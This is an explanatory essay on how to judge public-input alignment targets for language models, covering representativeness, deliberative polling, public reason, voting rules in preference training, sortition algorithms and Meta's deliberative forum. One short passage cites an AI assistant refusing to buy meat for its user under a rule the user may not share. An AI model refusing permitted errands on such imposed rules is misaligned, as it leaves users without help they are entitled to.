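# Representativeness or deliberation quality: how to judge a public alignment target

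## What a public alignment target is and three standards for judging it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work happens after the model has learned from a large body of text. Developers then train it further towards a description of how it should respond, called the alignment target. The target can be a list of written principles or a large set of answers that people have ranked from better to worse. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an alignment target more technically, as a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective function, the numerical score that training optimises.

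A public alignment target draws on what members of the public said they want. Usually, a developer's staff write the target instead, or contractors rank answers under the staff's instructions. There are three main standards for judging a public target: whether the people consulted match the population, whether they answered after information and discussion, and whether the target rests on reasons that its opponents could accept. A target can do well on one standard and badly on another.

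### Why ask the public at all

Reasonable people differ over which considerations bear on a decision and how much weight each deserves, and so do the major moral theories. A developer could justify building its values into a product by proving that they were right, but no such proof is available. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this lack of justification a "justificatory gap". In one of their examples, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user, following a rule that somebody chose and the user may well not share. Advocates of public input hope to fill the gap politically, by giving the people who live under such rules a say in them.

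Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, drew a similar conclusion from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Given what Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism", even someone who had found the true moral theory probably could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Gabriel therefore sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles for people who will continue to disagree.

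That is a reason to ask, but even a fair process can produce a bad rule. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms before. Whether experts should therefore have the larger say is a separate dispute. The paper also argues that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" usually reflects whichever people the developer's annotation budget happened to cover.

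### Four steps from opinion to behaviour

Klingefjord and colleagues split the work into eliciting values, reconciling them and training the model. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add the earlier question of which humans should provide the input. The process then has four steps: choosing whom to ask, collecting their views, combining them, and training the model on the result. An alignment target covers only how the model should behave, but the public could in principle have a say in much else. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions ranging from whether to build a system at all to which data to train it on.

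Organisers can choose whom to ask by simply buying access to an online survey panel. The more careful method is sortition, which means selection by lottery, usually with quotas for demographic groups. Organisers commonly start by posting invitations to a random sample of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that has catalogued these exercises. They then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, using quotas so that the final group resembles the population. A small group of citizens chosen this way to deliberate about a public question is called a mini-public.

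Mini-publics differ in how they collect views. Members of a citizens' assembly learn about the question from experts, stakeholders and affected groups, weigh the options with help from trained facilitators, and agree joint recommendations. In the cases the OECD had gathered by 2020, the average assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over roughly eleven months. A deliberative poll is shorter and larger, averaging 1.6 days and 226 people. Participants answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating, and they do not have to agree on anything. Organisers use these names loosely, and Česnulaitytė reclassified five "citizens' assemblies" in Britain and Canada as smaller citizens' juries or panels.

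Most input to AI training involves no deliberation. A person sees two answers and picks one. Such choices are quick to collect, but they reveal little about why the person made them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". Both candidate answers politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator's written explanation is that the other answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Without that explanation, a reader would guess that the annotator likes detail, because the choice alone fits a principle about thoroughness as well as one about courtesy.

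Combining the views takes an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many individual answers into one result. Citizens' assemblies most often settle their final recommendations by majority vote, although OECD guidelines describe the aim of such deliberation as "rough consensus", an option that a large proportion of members can at least live with. With ranked answers the rule is harder to spot, because it sits inside the training method. In preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, and in its commonest form the developer fits a reward model to their choices, that is, a second model that gives every answer a score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what this amounts to when people disagree. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to assign any score to any answer, the standard method ranks answers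 exactly as the Borda rule would. Under Borda, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, an answer's score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

The Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Many developers, however, first reduce each comparison to its majority winner and discard the minority's votes. This produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests an answer wins. Adding near-copies of an answer to the pool can also change the Borda ranking, even though nobody has changed their mind. This matters for language models because they can paraphrase one answer endlessly.

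The last step is to train the model on the target. If the target is a set of written principles (often called a constitution), the developer can have a language model compare answers using those principles and then train on the comparisons. If the target is a set of ranked answers, the developer trains on the rankings directly. Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is hard to trace how a particular ranking influenced a particular reply, and that short lists of principles tend to be vague and give no guidance when two principles conflict. Neither format is inherently more democratic. As Steingrüber and Baum stress, a panel of philosophers could supply the rankings and a public vote could supply the constitution, which is roughly how Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) obtained theirs in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

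OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) project shows the steps in practice. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, had them rank four candidate answers to each prompt and explain their choices, and turned the disagreements with its existing rulebook, the Model Spec, into proposed amendments. Company staff, not the public, then decided which proposals to adopt, which to defer and which to set aside, so the public's combined views did not alone determine the finished target.

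### The three standards

Under the fidelity standard, a public alignment target is better the more closely it matches the population as it is now. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) warns that the word "representative" has several meanings with different practical and normative implications, two of which need separate names here. Demographic fidelity is how closely the people consulted match the population in traits such as age, gender, education and region. Opinion fidelity is how closely the views collected match the views the population holds.

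A panel can have high demographic fidelity but low opinion fidelity. Its overall support for a rule is the sum of *w* × *s* over all demographic groups, where *w* is a group's share of the panel and *s* is the share of that group's panel members who favour the rule. Quotas set every *w* to its population value but don't control *s*, which will differ from its population value whenever people who accept an invitation think differently from demographically similar people who decline. For example, in *Who's in the Room?*, Daw compared a Swedish citizens' panel on food policy, which had demographic and geographic quotas, with a national survey and found significant differences on 9 of 16 questions before the panel had deliberated.

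An alignment target consists of views, not people, so opinion fidelity tests its content more directly than demographic fidelity does. Demographic fidelity is easier to check and serves partly as indirect evidence of opinion fidelity. It may also matter in its own right, if people care that someone like them took part.

The deliberation standard judges a target by how closely it matches the population's post-deliberation view, meaning what people would think about a question after balanced information and moderated discussion, rather than what they think today. Ordinary polls may record little more than a reaction to headlines because of what social scientists call "rational ignorance": a single citizen has little reason to study a question that millions of others will help to decide. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the opinions that emerge from a deliberative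 poll as "the conclusions the public would reach" if it were better informed and more engaged. That is an inference, since a whole country cannot go through the process. It also depends on the participants having been a fair sample at the start, so fidelity still matters in recruitment, even for people who think raw opinion is a poor guide.

Under the justification standard, a target is good to the extent that it has reasoned justification, meaning support by reasons that people who disagree could understand and accept as relevant. These reasons matter more than the number of people who favour the target. Accepting a reason as relevant is weaker than being persuaded by it. Someone can grant that a chatbot might sway voters, agree that this counts against letting it talk politics, and still think that other considerations outweigh it. The idea comes from Rawls's notion of public reason, which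 Bell and colleagues use to judge constitutions for AI. They summarise it as the demand that a constitution be acceptable to everyone over whom it holds authority. Gabriel discusses a related idea of Rawls's, the "overlapping consensus", in which people endorse the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. Such agreement is valuable, but it does not by itself show that anyone could understand anyone else's reasons. Applying the justification standard requires a record of people's reasons, which a dataset of bare rankings does not contain.

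### One question, three instructions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should give its own view on a contested political question, such as whether cities should cap rents. It asks a sample of people that matches the population in demographics and opinions, and 58% say no. The same people then spend a weekend reading balanced briefing material, questioning experts and talking in moderated small groups. When they answer again, 44% say no and 56% say yes.

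A swing of 14 points is large but plausible. In a 2010 deliberative poll in London, support for a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60% to 45%, according to Stanford University's figures.

Suppose the moderators also kept notes of the arguments. Opponents said that one company's product, talking to millions of voters, could tilt public opinion. Supporters said that a chatbot that dodges a sincere question is evasive, and that adults can hear an opinion and make up their own minds. Each camp conceded that the other had a point. The position whose reasons both camps could accept was that the chatbot should give a view only when asked, and should present the opposing case with it. The questionnaire had not offered that option.

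| Standard | What the developer learns | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 58% of a matched sample say no | Do not give your own view on contested political questions. |
| Deliberation | 56% say yes after deliberating | Give your own view on contested political questions. |
| Justification | Both camps accept the reasons for a third position | Give your own view only if the user asks for it, and present the opposing case with it. |

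The three instructions would make a chatbot behave differently. A user who asks for the arguments about rent control would get only the arguments under the fidelity and justification instructions, but would also get a verdict under the deliberation instruction. If the user then asks for the chatbot's own opinion, the model trained on the fidelity instruction declines, while the one trained on the justification instruction answers and adds the best case against its answer.

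The aggregation rule can also change the result, even if the same people are asked and their views stay the same. Suppose the developer had asked the original sample to rank three candidate replies: a refusal to give a view, a balanced reply that gives a view and the opposing case, and a view alone. The 58% rank them in that order. The other 42% put the balanced reply first, the view alone second and the refusal last. Under Copeland, the refusal wins because it beats each rival by 58 to 42. Under Borda, the balanced reply wins with 71%, the average of 42% against the refusal and 100% against the view alone, while the refusal scores 58%. The developer would therefore get the balanced reply by training on everyone's choices, but the refusal by first reducing each comparison to a majority verdict.

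Here the Borda count happens to select the same reply as the justification standard. But the calculation doesn't include anyone's reasons, so the balanced reply would have scored the same 71% if everyone had liked it only because it was longer.

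## The case for matching the population

A popular chatbot's rules apply to millions of people who had no part in writing them. If that is why we ask the public, those people all have an equal claim to a say, and a target that gives some of them extra weight needs a justification. The fidelity standard gives nobody extra weight, and it counts views that experts consider confused the same as any others.

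### Equal weight for every view

Political scientists made this argument about opinion polls long before it was applied to AI. In *The Citizen as Respondent*, his 1995 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Verba pointed out that political participation requires resources that people have in unequal amounts. The messages that reach a government therefore give a biased picture of what the public wants. A sample survey comes closest to removing this bias, because answering one requires no resources and the pollster picks the respondents instead of waiting for volunteers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Power* quotes his description of the survey as "rigorously egalitarian". Even so, Verba did not think surveys were a practical way to make representation more equal. An AI developer has more freedom than a government here, since it decides whose answers to train on.

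The usual sources of training feedback are biased too. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The contract workers who rated answers for one of OpenAI's early models were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. That age group was also among those that all nine models matched poorly. The link between raters and models is suggestive at best, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models, and models trained without feedback also matched older people poorly.

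Matching also means that nobody has to decide whose opinion is good enough. Suppose a developer counted only people who passed a test on how AI works. Somebody would have to write the test and choose the pass mark, and those who failed would probably differ from the rest in education and income. Whoever wrote the test would then have a large influence on the target. The developer has no such discretion under the fidelity standard, because careful and hasty views count equally.

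The obvious objection to matching the population is that hasty views make bad rules. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this does harm. One reply is to limit what the public decides. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), an opinion piece, proposes that the public define the values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. People can say whether a chatbot should volunteer its politics without understanding preference training. But their preferences are not fully separate from factual questions, since what they want depends partly on whether they believe a chatbot's politics would sway many voters. A defender of matching can admit this and add that democracies let people vote even when they are wrong about the facts.

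Outsiders can also check whether a target meets the standard. A census shows how many over-65s a panel should contain, and an independent survey can put the panel's questions to the wider public. It is harder to check that a discussion was balanced or that a reason is acceptable, because that requires judgement.

### Measuring the match

To compare opinions, a checker needs a number for how far apart two sets of answers are. The measure that Santurkar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023 is still in use. It applies to survey questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all". The public's answers form one distribution. The model's distribution consists of the probabilities that it gives to each answer when it reads the question. The distance between the two is the least total movement that turns one into the other, where moving the whole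 distribution by one place counts as 1. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. With N possible answers, the score for a question is

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The final figure is the average over all questions.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the distance on ten-point scales, which is to keep a running total for each distribution and add up the gaps between the totals. Suppose the public splits 10/20/30/40% across a question's four ordered answers and the model splits 0/0/20/80%.

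| Answer | Public | Model | Public, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 80 points, so the distance is 0.8. Dividing by 3 gives 0.267, and the score is about 0.73.

This measure takes the order of the answers into account. A simpler one, the total variation distance, ignores that order and is the share of answers that would have to change. Suppose everyone in a survey with four options answered "a great deal". By total variation, a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be as wrong as one that always answered "not at all". The score that Santurkar and colleagues use would be 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

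A score of 0.73 means little without something to compare it with, and it is easy to beat. A model that expressed no view and spread its answers evenly, 25% on each, would score 0.83 against the public in the table. One that gave the third answer every time would score 0.73, the same as the model in the example.

Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with 60 demographic groups on 1,498 questions from the American pollster Pew Research Center. Every group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's newer, feedback-trained models matched the public less closely than its older ones. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which lowers its score wherever people are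 divided.

GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, did no better. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested it on nearly the same questions and found a score of 0.688 against all respondents, 0.709 against Democrats and 0.662 against Republicans.

Recent models do much better when the task is to predict what the public thinks. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how Americans, and six groups of Americans, had answered 59 questions about economics. Converted to the same scale, its estimates score about 0.91, against 0.81 for an even split. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on new questions. Their predictions had a total variation distance of 0.03 to 0.04, meaning that they put 3 or 4 answers in 100 under the wrong option.

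These are forecasts, and a model can predict that 40% of people hold a view without ever expressing that view in its own answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues also told three smaller open models to answer as members of the public. The versions trained to be assistants scored 0.77 to 0.81 on the converted scale, while the same models before that training scored 0.85 or 0.86. Assistant training narrows the range of answers a model gives, so an inability to predict public opinion is probably not the main obstacle to a closer match.

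A developer could raise the representativeness score without consulting anybody. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on 200 right-leaning answers to economics questions, its score against the whole public rose from 0.688 to 0.708, and the gap between its Democratic and Republican scores almost vanished. But the model also began to volunteer extreme views in 28% of its replies to open questions about what it thought of particular groups, which the original model never did. Santurkar and colleagues had described their measure as a probe for understanding models and warned against optimising it indiscriminately.

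The score also treats each question separately. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, point out that a model could correctly estimate support for each of two policies but miss that people who favour one tend to oppose the other. They tested two ways of making a small model answer like particular groups, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Training on text written by a group's members brought the answers to individual questions closer to the group's. Telling the model which group to imitate did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between answers, though neither method came close to the real correlations.

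Even a perfect match leaves a developer with a choice, because a chatbot often needs one rule for everybody. *Who Gets Represented?* describes a common theory in social science that politicians who count all voters equally will adopt the median voter's position. In the table, the median member of the public gives the third answer. That is also the best-scoring choice for a model that must always answer the same way, but 70% of the public chose something else, so weighting everyone equally would still satisfy some people more than others.

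### Drawing a matched panel

A developer cannot question everyone, so it needs a panel, and the most developed way to choose one is sortition, or selection by lottery. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, focus on sortition's second lottery, which picks the panel from the people who accepted an invitation. Some groups, such as college graduates, are usually over-represented in this pool. Quotas correct for that by setting a lower and an upper limit for each trait, such as 19 to 21 women on a 40-person panel. Any group of the right size that meets every quota is a valid panel. There are usually far too many valid panels to list, and the lottery has to pick one of them.

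Older software filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. This usually produced a valid panel but didn't control each person's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues tested one widely used program on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%. The program tended to shut out people with several over-represented traits. Many political theorists value sortition because it gives everyone an equal chance to serve, so these unequal chances undermine a main reason for holding a lottery.

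Quotas usually make perfectly equal chances impossible, because the lottery has to pick people from scarce groups more often. The rule that Flanigan and colleagues developed, LEXIMIN, gets as close to equality as the quotas allow, with priority to whoever is worst off. It gives each valid panel *P* a probability *λ(P)*. Volunteer *i*'s chance of selection is then the total probability of the panels that include them:

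πᵢ = sum of λ(P) over all valid panels P that contain i

LEXIMIN sets the probabilities so that the smallest chance of selection in the pool is as large as possible. It then makes the second-smallest chance as large as possible without lowering the smallest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel using those probabilities.

In a small example, six people volunteer for two seats, which must go to one woman and one man, and also to one graduate and one non-graduate. Among the women, Anna has a degree, and Carla and Dina don't. Among the men, Emil and Farid have degrees, and Ben doesn't. Anna can serve only with Ben, while Carla and Dina can each serve with Emil or Farid, so there are five valid panels. If the organisers chose among these panels with equal probability, Anna and Ben would each have a 20% chance of serving and the other four people 40%. LEXIMIN raises the probability of the Anna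 and Ben panel to one third, which gives all six people a 33% chance.

In the pool of 1,727, LEXIMIN raised the smallest chance of selection from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. Across the ten panels, the smallest chance was between 26% and 65% of the average. Volunteers can also check their odds. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the LEXIMIN probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999 and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

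The rule also has weaknesses. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that a volunteer can sometimes guarantee a seat by lying about their traits, because LEXIMIN raises low chances without regard to high ones. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) add that the software gives only a few panels any chance of being drawn, so one person's selection can depend on another's. In the six-person case, it could equalise the chances with just three panels: Anna with Ben, Carla with Emil, and Dina with Farid. Carla and Farid would then never serve together, although no quota forbids it. De Azevedo and Gölz propose drawing evenly among all valid panels instead. This produces more varied panels but less equal chances, like the split between 20% and 40% in the six-person case.

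### Training on a matched panel

Few public datasets of preferences record who the raters were, which makes it hard to test whether matching the population changes a model. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues built in late 2023, does record this. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through an online work platform and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They let participants choose their own topics but encouraged them to discuss values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. PRISM includes samples meant to represent the US and Britain, but these match the census only on age, ethnicity and gender, and only imperfectly.

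Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to ask who benefits when different people choose the model. They drew groups of raters at random, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups made better choices, and models chosen by groups of American men suited the whole American sample less well than models chosen by groups drawn from the full sample. But models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the American sample better on average than those chosen by groups of 100 drawn from the full sample, while non-white people ended up worse off. A skewed panel can therefore do better on average satisfaction, so the case for matching has to rest at least partly on the equal claims of people whose dissatisfaction the average hides. No model pleased everyone, and even the most popular one was American raters' favourite only 45% of the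 time when shown next to three others.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on ratings from a panel drawn by lottery, a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO. They removed PRISM participants without usable ratings, which left 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons between pairs of answers. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each group's share to deviate by up to a tenth of its target. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members, and they drew it with the LEXIMIN algorithm.

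Training works by reducing a loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answer that the rater preferred and less likely to give the other one. Write *Lᵢ* for the average loss over all of rater *i*'s comparisons. Averaging within each rater first means that someone who supplied 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who supplied ten. DemPO has two versions. The hard panel uses only the people whom the lottery selected:

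L(hard) = (1/145) × sum of Lᵢ over the 145 panel members

The soft panel keeps everyone and weights each rater by their chance of selection:

L(soft) = (1/145) × sum of πᵢ × Lᵢ over all 1,394 raters

The divisor is 145 in both cases because the chances of selection add up to the number of seats.

Sana and colleagues applied both versions to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that had not yet been trained as an assistant. For comparison, they trained one copy on all the PRISM data, unweighted, and another on PRISM's representative US sample. They judged the models against the 75-clause constitution that Huang and colleagues had obtained from a public vote of about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

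| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, where a probability of 0.5 would be a tie, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all raters with probability 0.618 and the one trained on the US sample with probability 0.576. The soft panel's model beat the all-raters model with probability only 0.520. The models ranked in the same order under every aggregation rule that Sana and colleagues tried, including Borda and Copeland, and also when they repeated the experiment with two smaller Llama models.

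This is weaker evidence for matching than it first appears, because something besides demographics probably helped the hard panel. That panel, a tenth of the raters chosen to resemble the country, produced a model closer to the American public's stated wishes than all the raters together did. But the soft panel gained far less. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft loss equals the average of the hard loss over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn, so if the demographic mix explained most of the hard panel's gain, the soft panel should have gained roughly as much. The results do not contradict the proof, which concerns the loss and not the finished model.

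Luck is one possible explanation, because Sana and colleagues drew only one panel. Their 95% interval for the 0.618 figure runs from 0.602 to 0.634, but it comes from resampling the judge's rankings. It covers variation in the questions and the judging, but not the variation from drawing a different 145 people.

The models also differed in how often their training data was repeated. All of them received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times on average, and the model trained on all raters went through its own twice. The two models trained on few people beat the two trained on many. Sana and colleagues checked part of this by retraining the small-data models with fewer updates, until they had changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Even then, the hard panel's model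 was trained on each comparison about 12 times.

Sana and colleagues matched the panel to American demographics but drew it from PRISM's raters worldwide, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, with another 27 in Britain. The panel still did better than a sample of 230 American raters on a test of American values. Perhaps the extra quotas, such as religion and marital status, matter more than where people live. The difference could also come from giving each rater equal weight, which Sana and colleagues describe for the hard and soft panels but not for the US sample. In that case, the result would support equal weighting more than it supports matching the census.

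The yardstick has the advantage of coming from people other than the PRISM raters, so the raters were not marking their own work. But it records what another group of Americans voted for, so closeness to it is evidence only of opinion fidelity. A model could come first on this test even if the public's rules were badly thought out. The judge, GPT-5.2, is another weak point. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, but it could still have repeatedly misread what the voters meant by a clause, and Sana and colleagues leave human judging to future work.

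Some of these doubts would be fairly easy to settle. Sana and colleagues could draw a dozen panels from the same lottery and a dozen random groups of 145 raters without quotas, then train a model on each. If the models trained on the matched panels still did better, the demographic mix would explain the advantage.

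## The case for views formed after deliberation

A matched panel gives every answer equal weight, but equal weight is less useful if many of the answers are guesses. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, has criticized ordinary polls for this since the late 1980s. His alternative, the deliberative poll, also starts with a sample of the public, but participants get information and a chance to debate before anyone counts their views.

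### Answers made up on the spot

Because of rational ignorance, most people have not studied the policy questions pollsters ask about. They may make up an answer on the spot that they might not repeat a week later. *Considered Opinions*, an account of deliberative polling in Britain, describes an ordinary poll as showing what the public actually thinks, "however little, irreflective, and changeable that may be".

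Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that political equality has grown as deliberation has declined, with one gained by giving up the other. Referendums, primary elections and opinion polls have all given ordinary citizens a more equal say. But most citizens know and think very little about politics, so a decision by referendum involves far less deliberation than a decision by a legislature. They see a deliberative poll as an attempt to have both equality and deliberation.

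Many people seem to lack a settled view on chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta ran with Stanford in October 2023. Before the discussions, 23.5% of the American participants said they didn't know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should be unable to answer questions outside that role. Only 19.5% could say what kind of data language models train on. These people had volunteered to spend a weekend discussing AI, so the wider public probably knew even less.

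A "don't know" does little harm to an alignment target, because the developer can see it and leave it out. People who have no view but pick an answer anyway are a bigger problem, because the developer can't tell their answers from everyone else's.

### The procedure

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 British citizens spent two days on crime policy, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. The method has changed little since. Fishkin (2018) explains that an advisory committee with members from different sides of the issue sets the agenda and writes the briefing materials. Pollsters question a random sample of the public before inviting its members to the event, so the first questionnaire records what people thought beforehand. Fishkin and Luskin mention in *The Academic debate* that participants fill in another questionnaire,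 with some additional questions, when they arrive.

At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, but the groups don't vote or draft anything. After hearing the experts' answers, participants privately fill in the questionnaire again.

A good deliberative poll also has a control group, whose members answer both questionnaires but skip the event. Opinions can shift between the two dates for other reasons, such as a news story, and the control group shows by how much. The estimated effect of taking part is

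effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

A control group can show that the event changed people's opinions, but not that the new opinions are better.

Meta's 2023 forum followed this plan online, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those, and 1,545 took part. They kept the other 1,502 as possible controls, and 1,108 of these finished. Each country deliberated separately, in its own language. Software took the place of moderators, managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet people to talk, intervening when someone was uncivil and guiding each group through 38 proposals with arguments for and against.

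The samples fell short of the ideal because YouGov draws on panels that people choose to join, and only 9.4% of those interviewed deliberated. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender, education and other traits, and call them generalisable to each country's population. They compared participants with the control group to check opinions as well as demographics. But the controls had also volunteered, so this comparison cannot show whether volunteers think like everybody else.

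### What changed in Meta's forum

Participants rated most proposals from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after deliberation. An asterisk means the average rating changed significantly more or less than the control group's did.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30* | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38* | 44 → 34* |
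| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83* | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88* | 67 → 78* |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62* | 47 → 52 |
| Be able to give responses some find offensive, if users are informed | 56 → 50* | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
| Allow any use, including romantic relationships, if users are informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37* | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

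The clearest result concerns chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. Before deliberating, 44% of the American participants favoured this and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% favoured it and 52% opposed it. Their average rating fell by 0.97 points and the control group's by 0.37, which leaves an effect of about 0.60. The effect in Brazil was almost twice as large, at 1.15 points. A developer that had relied on the first American questionnaire could have concluded that people don't mind undisclosed memory.

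Other changes look smaller when compared with the control group. German participants became less favourable towards chatbots that are as humanlike as possible without the user knowing, and their average rating fell by 0.69. But the average rating also fell by 0.50 among the German controls, who had read no briefing and met no experts. The difference of 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 questions in four countries, making 144 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven would be significant by chance. They found 30, with eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the US. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but on most questions the effect was too small to detect in groups of this size.

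The forum also asked how often a chatbot should remind users that they are talking to a bot. Before deliberating, Americans most often chose a reminder with every reply (34%). Afterwards only 19% chose it, and a single notice at registration came first with 39%, just ahead of periodic reminders with 37%. Following the later answers instead of the earlier ones would produce a noticeably different chatbot.

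But it is doubtful that deliberation revealed a more considered view here. On an averaged version of the question, where a higher score means rarer reminders, the American participants moved from 2.18 to 2.33, while the controls moved from 2.56 to 2.52. Participants therefore moved towards, but did not reach, a position that similar people already held without discussion. Perhaps they started out unusually keen on reminders and drifted back towards the average.

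The same thing may have happened in Germany, where participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the event. German participants became more willing to allow romantic relationships with chatbots, for example, but their average rating was still lower than the controls' afterwards.

The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose after deliberation from 34% to 50% in the US and from 40% to 60% in Germany. Half the American participants still couldn't pick the right definition after a weekend on the subject. Views formed after deliberation are therefore the views of people who know somewhat more than before, which falls short of informed public opinion.

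### Net and gross change

All these figures are changes in totals, and a total can stay nearly the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, and 18 switch from no to yes while 12 switch from yes to no. The gross change is 30, the number of people who switched, but the net change is only 6, the amount by which the yes total rose.

The totals don't reveal how many people switched, but they do set limits. If the share saying yes was *p* before and *q* after, then

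|q − p| ≤ gross change ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

In Spain, the share of participants who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds about this. That is the net change, so it is the smallest share who could have adopted or dropped this preference. The largest possible share is 91%, which would require everyone who originally held the preference to drop it and a larger group to adopt it. The actual share is presumably much closer to 16%, but the totals alone are not enough to determine it.

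A developer that trains on the totals needs only the net change in opinion. The gross change, meaning how many people switched, matters for Fishkin's argument because it bears on whether people had real opinions before deliberating. If 30 people in 100 switch, good arguments may have persuaded some in each direction, or many of them may have been guessing both times.

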